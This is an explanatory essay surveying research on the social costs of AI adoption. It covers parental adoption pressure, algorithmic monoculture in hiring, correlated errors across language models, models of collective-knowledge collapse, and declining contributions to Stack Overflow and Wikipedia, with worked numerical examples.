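In Arthur's model, a technology improves as more people adopt it. Adoption by others can also make life worse for anyone who refuses. In both cases, the advantage of adopting over refusing grows as adoption spreads, so counting adopters doesn't show which effect is present. But in the second case, everyone may adopt the tool and be worse off as a result.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for this pressure among parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. Their two main experiments had 1,992 participants. The first had 993, all in the United States. Each parent stated the most she would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for her child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the teenagers in her state used AI. One participant in a hundred then received the subscription if she had valued it above a randomly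 chosen sum of money, and received that sum if she had not. This rule gave parents a reason to answer honestly.

Each additional 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers raised parents' average offer for the subscription by $1.83, and a rise from 20 to 80 percent increased it by more than 60 percent. The researchers had also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students who had learned with AI scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. These parents now expected AI to harm such skills, but they offered about as much as the others. However, 57 percent of them would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

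Parents also have reasons other than fear to buy AI, since their average offer at 20 percent use was already about three-fifths of the offer at 80 percent. In the second experiment, which did not mention any short-term benefits of AI, the warning reduced demand somewhat more. About half of the people recruited failed a question about how the payment worked and could not take part. Answering for four levels of use side by side may also have encouraged parents to raise their offers from one level to the next. In a further experiment, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly raise their opinion of the product, which is evidence against the idea that they took popularity as a sign of quality.

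Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by adopting the tool, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody adopted it. In a smaller follow-up with 200 parents, however, most said they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers did not. Those parents would need a way to stop together, but they would then need little enforcement to keep AI out of schools. In a true prisoner's dilemma, any agreement to stop would need constant enforcement.

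*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), also co-written by Bursztyn, found a similar conflict among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, they wanted to be paid to give up their own account while others kept theirs, but would have paid to have everyone's accounts closed, including their own.

Advice bureaus may compete for grants, even though they do not compete for customers. A bureau that takes the easiest route from the status quo to the rebuilt bureau will resolve only 58 cases a week for a period. If every other bureau resolves 60, it is 2 behind. If the others have all bought chatbots and resolve 70, it is 12 behind, and a funder who closes the weakest bureau each year may close it before the senior advisers arrive. The bureau may buy the chatbot just to avoid that risk. Competition can also lead two firms to adopt the same hiring tool and both end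 up with worse staff, even though the tool is more accurate than the method it replaces.

### When quality falls as use spreads

Arthur assumed that a technology gets better, or at least more useful, as more people adopt it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, changes this assumption for people who hand work to AI without checking it. His formula for the value of doing so is

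U<sub>A</sub>(n<sub>A</sub>) = P<sub>A</sub>(n<sub>A</sub>)/C<sub>A</sub> + r·n<sub>A</sub>.

P<sub>A</sub> is the quality of the results, C<sub>A</sub> is the effort they take, and r·n<sub>A</sub> is Arthur's term for the gain from doing what others do. Quality may improve at first, but past some level of adoption it declines, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge the results.

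Suppose that an adviser who accepts the chatbot's drafts gets 70 percent of her answers right for one unit of effort, while checking everything gets 85 percent right for two units. Per unit of effort, accepting drafts scores 70 and checking them scores 42.5, leaving aside any benefit from doing what her colleagues do. As use spreads, the share of correct drafts could fall to 43 percent before she had any reason to start checking, if checking still got 85 percent right. If following her colleagues adds 10 to the score for accepting drafts, the share could fall to 33 percent. Both figures are far below the initial 70 percent, even though accepting the drafts was the better choice for her at every step.

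That result depends on dividing quality by effort, which treats halving the quality of an answer as an even trade for halving the work. A client who got a wrong answer about an eviction would disagree, and so would a bureau held responsible for it. If the adviser faced the consequences of her own mistakes, she would start checking much sooner.

Hila does not think everyone must end up delegating. A lasting minority of users who check their results could keep standards from collapsing, and institutions could demand evidence of where an answer came from. He also expects widespread delegation to become unstable once people can no longer tell good work from bad and errors pile up. The paper contains no data, so the decline in quality is an assumption, and some technologies improve with use. In RAND's model of self-driving cars, more miles on the road made the cars safer. A chatbot might also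 improve if its supplier learns from its mistakes, even while the advisers who use it get worse at catching those mistakes.

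## How a more accurate tool can worsen decisions when everyone uses it

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a simple model to prove that two competing firms can both hire worse staff after adopting the same, more accurate tool. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same tool, so their errors coincide. The loss in this model occurs under ordinary conditions, whereas warnings about monoculture usually concern a rare disaster, like a disease that destroys a whole crop.

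### Two firms and three candidates

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy an algorithm's ranking. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. That firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the other hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

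Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by q. Compared with the correct ranking ABC, ACB and BAC are q times as likely, BCA and CAB are q² times as likely, and CBA is q³ times as likely. A smaller q means a more accurate ranking, and the best candidate is ranked first with probability 1/(1 + q + q²). The recruiters, with q = 0.50, rank the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm, with q = 0.46, does so 59.8 percent of the time.

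The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then gets 1.236, down from 1.241, a loss of about half a percent. A firm that tested the algorithm while its rival still used a recruiter would have correctly measured a gain of nearly 3 percent.

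The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm, since the average value of its hire rises from 1.429 to 1.472. But the firm that hires second loses more, as its average falls from 1.054 to 1. A recruiter would give it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. With the algorithm, it uses the same list as its rival, which has already taken the top name, so it gets the second. In this example, the second name is worth exactly 1 on average however accurate the algorithm is, so a better algorithm doesn't help that firm.

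The two firms' hires are worth the most in total, 2.505, when only one firm uses the algorithm. The total is 2.483 with two recruiters and 2.472 when both firms use the algorithm.

### The theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen whenever a way of ranking candidates meets two conditions. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> be the values of the first and second candidates in π.

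- *Preference for the first position*: E[π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>2</sub> | π<sub>1</sub> ≠ σ<sub>1</sub>] > 0. When the two rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on a list is still better on average than the second name. A firm that hires second therefore does better with a new ranking than with the one its rival has just used.
- *Preference for weaker competition*: E[π<sub>1</sub><sup>(−σ<sub>1</sub>)</sup>] < E[π<sub>1</sub><sup>(−τ<sub>1</sub>)</sup>], where σ now comes from a more accurate source than π and τ, and the superscript means that the candidate in brackets has already gone. A firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it chose with a less accurate ranking.

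By the theorem, under these conditions, for any recruiter accuracy θ<sub>H</sub> there is a higher algorithm accuracy θ<sub>A</sub> at which each firm does best to use the algorithm, whatever the other does. At that accuracy, however, the firms' combined payoff would be higher if both used recruiters.

The proof looks for the point at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm has no preference between the algorithm and its own recruiter. Let U<sub>A</sub> and U<sub>H</sub> be the average payoffs of the firm that hires first, with the algorithm and with a recruiter. Let U<sub>AH</sub> be the payoff of a firm that hires second with its recruiter after a rival has used the algorithm, and define U<sub>AA</sub> and U<sub>HH</sub> in the same way. The firm prefers the algorithm if

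U<sub>A</sub> + U<sub>AA</sub> > U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>AH</sub>.

If the algorithm is only as accurate as a recruiter, U<sub>A</sub> equals U<sub>H</sub>, and the preference for the first position makes the right side larger. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the left side is larger. At some accuracy in between, the two sides are equal. The firms' total with the algorithm is then U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>AH</sub>. Because of the preference for weaker competition, this is less than U<sub>H</sub> + U<sub>HH</sub>, the total with two recruiters. A slightly better algorithm tips both firms into using it but is not enough of an improvement to close the gap. (Against a rival with a recruiter, the more accurate ranking is always the better choice.)

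In the example, suppose one firm already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate first less than 59.3 percent of the time, the other firm does better to keep its recruiter. Above 60.5 percent, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. Only between those two figures do both firms adopt it and end up worse off, and the loss never exceeds 0.8 percent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan found similarly small losses in some other cases. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. With three candidates, normally distributed errors and candidate values centred on zero, the loss was about 4 percent. These percentages depend heavily on where zero is set on the scale of value. If each hire in the example is paid wages worth 1, the algorithm reduces the firms' net gain from 0.241 to 0.236, a loss of more than 2 percent. If wages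 are worth 1.24, the firms make a tiny profit with recruiters and a small loss with the algorithm.

The conditions also fail for some ways of ranking. In the Plackett–Luce model, each name in a ranking is a fresh draw from those that remain, so taking the next name on a used list is as good as getting a new list, and sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and Laplace-distributed errors, sharing one list can be better than using separate lists of the same accuracy.

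The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow down all traffic, and Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their result to this paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly and everyone needs 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time to drive is built between the narrow roads, and every driver uses both narrow roads. The trip now takes 80 minutes, but a driver who went back to a wide road would need 85.

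### What happens in a larger market

With many firms, the loss can be much larger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with more applicants than jobs, in which each firm sees a score equal to an applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff is set so that acceptances exactly fill the jobs.

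If the firms evaluate applicants independently, an applicant gets a job when her highest score clears the cutoff. With enough firms, and as long as very large errors are rare, the highest score separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly, so nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants. A shared tool makes the same mistake about a person at every firm. The firms can therefore end up with worse staff even if the tool is much more accurate than any single firm's own method.

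Peng and Garg reach a more favourable result for applicants. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether firms share a tool or judge independently. With a shared tool, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take her first choice, so applicants do better on average. The shared tool also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications. The applicants who lose most are strong ones whom the tool misjudges, since firms judging independently would almost certainly have hired them.

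In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) respond to the common objection that a person whom the shared tool rejects will be rejected by every firm. (Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model.) They point out that the number of jobs is fixed, and that the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of going without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

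The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work Hedden and Raghavan criticise, is more concerned with software that decides which applications a person will read. When employers share such a tool, fewer applicants have their application read by anyone. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having an application read is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. They add that if every available tool is extremely biased against some group, sharing one of them is certain to shut a group out, while using a mixture might not. If no tool is that biased, a shared tool cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could.

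Their answer about exclusion is convincing where the number of jobs is fixed and firms have time to fill them. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms instead choose simultaneously whom to interview and make an offer to everyone who passes. Two firms with the same list may then pursue the same person, leaving one with an unfilled job.

### Can firms recover the lost information?

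Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously than exclusion, but they object that human recruiters don't make independent errors either, since they tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. In the two-firm example, such shared habits can remove the paradox. If these habits make the two recruiters produce the same ranking more than about one time in five, and their rankings are otherwise independent, the recruiters do no better than the shared algorithm.

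A shared tool could also be an ensemble, which combines many separate assessments into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent assessments hired the best people. Firms that each used their own assessment did almost as well, and firms that shared a single ordinary assessment did worst. But an ensemble that needed every hiring manager's opinion would save little work, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles of this kind are practical.

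They think the lack of exploration is perhaps the best objection to monoculture. If a tool always recommends whoever looks best so far, a good candidate who starts with a run of bad luck may never get another chance. In a simulation in which firms chose among 100 candidates for 200 rounds, firms that started with different information did better than firms that all started with the same information. Pooling everyone's initial information led to hires with an even higher total value. Large online platforms already reduce the problem by deliberately showing some uncertain options to learn about them.

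Firms may also correct the problem themselves, because a firm can profit from hiring good candidates whom the shared tool overlooks. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculate how much harm can remain when firms choose their tools freely. (Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the two-firm model, is a different person.) The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. They prove that it is at most 2, for any number of firms and tools, if each ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, whatever it does with the others.

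The proof divides the candidates whom firms would hire in the best arrangement into two groups. In equilibrium, firms that choose earlier hire the first group, so the equilibrium total includes that group's value. Candidates in the second group are still available when the firm that would have hired them chooses. That firm could have hired someone at least as good on average by changing tools, but it chose not to, so the equilibrium total is also at least as large as the second group's value. One of the two groups must account for at least half of the best total, so the equilibrium total must be at least half of it too.

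Kleinberg and colleagues consider this reassuring, and it does rule out an unlimited loss. But it still allows a loss of up to half the possible value, and they give an example that comes close. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth nearly 1, and a vast number are worth nothing. Every firm chooses a shared ranking that always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Only one of the two good candidates is then likely to be hired, although another available ranking would have placed both near the top.

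Biased rankings weaken the guarantee. If the right order of two candidates can be only half as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises from 2 to 5. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow with the number of firms. The bound applies only when no hire has a negative value, so it does not cover firms that can hire someone whose wages exceed their value. In the two-firm example, which meets the bound's assumptions if we ignore wages, the ratio is only 1.014.

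Whether competition restores variety depends on who makes the decisions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded them for differing. People in the same kind of game learned to differ. A firm that hands its whole hiring strategy to a language model may therefore miss the candidates its rivals overlook, even though it would profit from finding them.

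### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

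They then had 20 models score real résumés and simulated firms that interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly assigned models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable. In a separate simulation of hiring, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models from different companies. The errors of the latest models coincide more than those of a random mixture, but in that simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

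Some of this agreement may arise only because certain questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. However, they estimated difficulty from the models' own failures, so a weakness that all the models share looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, even though these models probably share much of their training. They concluded that some monoculture remained in the more varied of the two datasets.

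To find out whether replacing people with models makes errors coincide more, we have to measure people as well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged short texts, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the judges provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On the other two datasets, they were equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

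So people's errors coincide too, but less than the models' do. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli also measured each question's difficulty by how much those annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained only a small part of the models' failure to perform like independent voters. This suggests that the questions many models get wrong are often not the ones people find difficult, which fits Jo and colleagues' warning.

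Asking several models and taking the majority answer helps less when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user without the answer key cannot tell which one.

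Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and an error in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model appear to fail.

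### When the loss is large enough to matter

In hiring, when one firm overlooks a good candidate, the next firm can still hire her, and someone fills every job. This keeps the loss small when there are few firms. A shared tool can do more damage when it gives advice, because the number of people who get a correct answer isn't fixed.

Suppose a town has two advice bureaus that each resolve 60 percent of their cases, and clients who get no solution at one go to the other. If the bureaus' failures are independent and both can handle the extra visits, 84 percent of clients eventually get a solution. If both bureaus switch to the same chatbot and it resolves 70 percent of cases, each bureau does better on its own, but a second visit produces the same answer as the first. The share of clients who get a solution therefore falls from 84 to 70 percent.

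That is an extreme case, because many people never seek a second opinion and some have problems that no adviser could solve. If a share s of unsuccessful clients try the other bureau, and it solves the problem for a share r of them, the human bureaus resolve 60 + 40sr percent of cases. This is more than the chatbot's 70 percent only if sr exceeds one quarter. If half of the unsuccessful clients try again and the other bureau helps fewer than half of them, the shared chatbot is still the better choice. A chatbot that resolved more than 84 percent of cases would be better even if every unsuccessful client tried again and the human bureaus' failures were fully independent.

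As in the hiring example, the best result comes from using the tool in only one place. Up to 88 percent of clients get a solution if one bureau adopts the chatbot, the other keeps its advisers, and clients start with the chatbot.

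## How good individual advice can run down shared knowledge

When an adviser works out why a client's benefit payments stopped, she solves that client's problem. She may also discover how the benefits office applies a new rule, and if she writes this down, every other advice bureau can use it. When a chatbot solves the problem instead, the client does just as well, but nobody writes down how the office applies the rule.

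Shared knowledge is knowledge that anyone in a community can use and that grows as a by-product of individual effort. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI advice helps everyone who uses it but reduces shared knowledge over time, in some cases until none remains.

### Effort that does two jobs

Each person in the model has to judge correctly both what is the same for everybody, such as the current benefit rules, and what is specific to her own case, such as a client's rent and savings. These two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. The model also assumes that knowing the details of a case is useless to someone who has the rules wrong.

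The same effort, e, produces both kinds of knowledge. Someone who investigates a case learns its details, which helps her directly, and adds a little to what her community knows, which helps people who come later. Her addition is too small to affect her, so she works only as hard as the details are worth to her. AI advice gives her those details without the work.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. X is the precision of general knowledge. The precision of a person's knowledge of her own case is

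Y = σ<sup>−2</sup> + λ<sub>I</sub>e + τ,

where σ<sup>−2</sup> is what she knows without trying, λ<sub>I</sub>e is what her effort adds, and τ is the accuracy of the AI advice. An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. With precision X, the chance of that is G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version of the model, a decision pays 1 if both estimates are right and 0 otherwise. After subtracting the cost of effort, the average benefit is

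G(X)·G(Y) − e<sup>α</sup>/α.

Better general knowledge raises G(X), which makes effort more worthwhile, but better AI advice makes it less so, because someone who already knows her case well gains little by studying it further.

General knowledge passes from one generation of users, or cohort, to the next according to

1/X<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(X<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>G</sub>I·e<sub>t</sub>) + Σ².

Here, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ<sub>G</sub> is how much each unit of effort contributes, and Σ² is change in the world, such as new rules that make old notes useless. If nobody makes an effort, X shrinks with every cohort.

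### Five cohorts with a chatbot

This example uses invented numbers, unrelated to the bureau's weekly totals: α = 1.2, λ<sub>I</sub> = 5, λ<sub>G</sub>I = 30, and σ<sup>−2</sup> = Σ² = 0.5. Without AI, general knowledge holds steady at X = 1.53. Then a chatbot with accuracy τ = 2 becomes available. The last column gives the average benefit in points, where 100 means a decision that is always right and takes no effort.

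| Cohort | General knowledge right | Own case right | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 78% | 75% | 49 |
| First | 78% | 89% | 69 |
| Second | 65% | 89% | 58 |
| Third | 57% | 89% | 51 |
| Fourth | 51% | 89% | 45 |
| Fifth | 47% | 89% | 42 |

The first cohort gains 20 points. About half of that comes from better decisions and half from effort saved, since its members work about 99 percent less than people did before. They also inherit all the general knowledge that earlier cohorts built up, but later cohorts inherit less and less. The fourth does worse than people did before the chatbot, and the fiftieth gets only about 14 points.

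In this example, each person in every cohort is better off using the chatbot than refusing it. A member of the fifth cohort who did all her own research would get about 27 points instead of 42, because she would have to work harder and the general knowledge available to her would be just as poor.

### The accuracy threshold

A steady state is a level of general knowledge that reproduces itself from one cohort to the next. The number of steady states depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its return falls by 1 percent. In the illustration the elasticity is 5, so a 10 percent lower return cuts effort by about 41 percent.

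If the elasticity is above 4 and AI advice is not too accurate, there are three steady states. One has high knowledge, one has none, and the third is a tipping point between them. A community that starts above the tipping point moves to the high-knowledge state, and one that starts below it ends up with no knowledge. As the advice gets more accurate, the tipping point rises and the level of knowledge in the high state falls. At some level of accuracy the two meet and disappear, and the only remaining steady state is zero knowledge, so a small improvement in the advice can cause a large long-run loss of knowledge.

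This trap does not exist when the elasticity is below 4, and a community with any general knowledge settles at a positive level of it. But that level still falls as advice improves, and the benefit approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit.

The same invented numbers show why the long-run benefit can peak below full accuracy.

| AI accuracy τ | Own case right with no effort | Long-run benefit |
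|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 53 |
| 1 | 78% | 50 |
| 2 | 89% | 0 |

At first, better advice adds more than the lost effort takes away. But each further gain in accuracy improves decisions less, and general knowledge becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

Better pooling of what people learn does not have this drawback. It leaves the next cohort with more general knowledge, which improves decisions and gives people more reason to study their own cases. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. But pooling gives limited protection against accurate AI. In a very large community with α = 1.2, doubling the number of people who pool their knowledge raises the collapse threshold by only about 0.28.

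AI can do some of the work of pooling knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge still runs down as advice becomes more accurate, unless AI's help with pooling grows fast enough to make up for the lost effort. Using a related model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that people learn less well about at least one subject when a single global AI system replaces several specialised ones, each trained on local or topic-specific beliefs.

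### Making advice worse on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first switch the advice off until knowledge recovers, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy.

In the illustration, a cap of τ = 0.5 from the start gives the first cohort 56 points instead of 69 and the second 54 instead of 58. From the third cohort on, people do better with the cap. If the regulator waits until the fifth cohort and then switches the chatbot off, that cohort's benefit drops from 42 points to 27. The next cohort, with a capped chatbot, gets about 51. (With these numbers the cap alone would also bring recovery, but more slowly.)

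The proof that this policy is best uses average benefit over an endless future, which gives no weight to the people who live through the change, such as patients given deliberately less accurate medical advice. The regulator would also have to know the best level of accuracy for each field and stop people from using uncapped tools from elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the remedy politically infeasible and prefer to improve how validated human knowledge is pooled. That seems the better first step because, in the model, it helps whether or not a collapse is coming.

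### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who had limited access to ChatGPT, and two dealt with mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow fell relative to the other sites. The drop averaged 15 percent over six months and reached about 25 percent by the end.

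ChatGPT took over good questions as well as bad ones. Votes on posts hardly changed, and users with 11 to 100 earlier posts cut back about as much as those with 1 to 10. The number of posts tended to fall more for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found a similar drop of about 20 percent within 15 weeks, but no effect on Reddit, where people also go for company.

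Stack Overflow was already shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so AI cannot be the only cause. The later fall was far steeper. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, counts 109,120 new questions in November 2022, 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. The share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Nobody can repeat the original comparison for these years, because AI has since become good at mathematics and easier to get in Russia and China.

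The loss might not matter much if AI answered only the easy questions, but advanced questions seem to have declined too. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort a sample of 54,600 questions, mainly about Python programming, by difficulty. The share of advanced questions rose from 15 percent before ChatGPT to 53.8 percent three years later, while basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7 percent. They conclude that the more complex knowledge persists. But the total number of questions fell so much that, if those shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions still dropped from about 16,400 a month to about 2,200.

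The people who answer questions in online communities are leaving too. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an increasing rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

### Wikipedia has held up better

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) studied twelve language editions of Wikipedia and found little sign that ChatGPT had affected the number of edits or editors. An average over millions of articles could hide losses on particular subjects, so *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) had an early ChatGPT model write its own versions of 2,206 popular and fairly new articles, then compared the articles it could imitate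 well with those it could not.

Among articles up to six months old, those ChatGPT could imitate well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to those it imitated badly. They also lost about seven edits a month on the same comparison, but that estimate is too uncertain to be conclusive. Much of the gap arose because the badly imitated articles became more active after ChatGPT's release, while the well-imitated ones changed little.

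A longer study, *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), covers 25 years of English Wikipedia. Activity dropped when ChatGPT came out, but for the pages where editors discuss articles and set policy, the study found no lasting change in the trend beyond what changes in article editing would explain. Wikipedia's editors often write for reasons other than solving a problem of their own, which may be why they kept going. This suggests that the model fits some communities much better than others.

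### Has the discussion moved elsewhere?

These studies count public contributions, whereas the model depends on how much effort people put into learning. A programmer may work just as hard as before without posting the result. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the sudden collapse in the model depends. The drop in Stack Overflow contributions does not measure it either.

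They also suggest that the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In *Coding Alone?*, Jiang (2026) followed about 38,000 freelance programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, a programmer who produced more in a given quarter usually also participated more in public discussion. Afterwards, this link was about 44 percent weaker. Among 237 programmers who answered a survey, the timing of the change matched when each of them started using AI. But Jiang could not see private channels, so some of the missing discussion may have continued there.

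Stack Overflow's head of community makes a similar argument. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes her company's reply that critics confuse a change in how people access knowledge with its disappearance. The company has an interest in saying so, but the old answers are still online. However, if a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat with an AI, a stranger with the same problem cannot find the solution. The AI company might pass the solution on by training its next model on the chat, but then the knowledge belongs to the AI company.

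Kallel and El Louadi also ask what people do with the effort they save. If they use it on new problems and publish what they find, shared knowledge could grow, and the model's central mechanism would fail. The estimated fall in advanced questions on Stack Overflow doesn't suggest that this is happening there, but people could be publishing their results as software or research papers instead.

### Training AI on AI

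When people post less, there is also less human writing to train AI on. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models tend to lose rare content first and then accuracy. Researchers call this model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) treats it as a social dilemma. In the paper's model, two people produce something together. Each can do her part herself, hand it to AI or do nothing, and each gets half the total value of their contributions.

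In one of their examples, a person's own contribution has a total value of 4.5, split equally with a partner, and takes effort equivalent to 2. If everyone does their own work, each gets 2.5. Using AI takes only 1.5 in effort and the work is just as good at first, so the first person to use it gets 3. AI's work gets worse as more people use it, and the population settles where half use AI and the value of an AI contribution has fallen to 3.5. At that point, using AI saves a person 0.5 in effort and reduces her own share of the value by 0.5, so she has no reason to switch back. Her partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort. People now get 2.25 on average, less than the 2.5 they got before AI existed.

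Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare in this way if people would do the task without AI and model collapse is strong enough that some people keep doing it themselves. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare even with strong collapse. The argument's weak point is its assumption that more use makes AI worse. AI developers can filter their training data and pay for new human work, and so far their models have kept improving while AI text has spread across the internet.

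### Knowledge that does not depend on users' effort

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the literary scholar Hollis Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people. She cites research on human evolution that found that about a third of adult women in every population studied were past childbearing age and still productive. Robbins argues that such people pass on knowledge for the sake of those who depend on them, so they have no reason to stop when a chatbot solves their own problems. Even a few of them would keep general knowledge from falling to zero.

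AI can also supply general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results. Their examples include faster ways to multiply matrices and systems that prove theorems.

Both objections have the same effect on the mathematics. They add a constant, s, to what each cohort contributes:

1/X<sub>t+1</sub> = 1/(X<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>G</sub>I·e<sub>t</sub> + s) + Σ².

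Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under this equation for knowledge made by AI, general knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. They conclude that their main results hold as long as AI cannot fully replace human contributions.

That is true of the direction of the effect, but its size can change a great deal. In the illustration with τ = 2, an s equal to about 5 percent of what people contributed before the chatbot is enough to keep the long-run benefit at 49 points, the same as without AI. If s fully replaces the human contribution, the benefit stays at 69. The equation also holds s fixed while advice improves, although the same advances in AI may well raise s too. Anyone who predicts a collapse therefore has to show that these other sources will supply very little.

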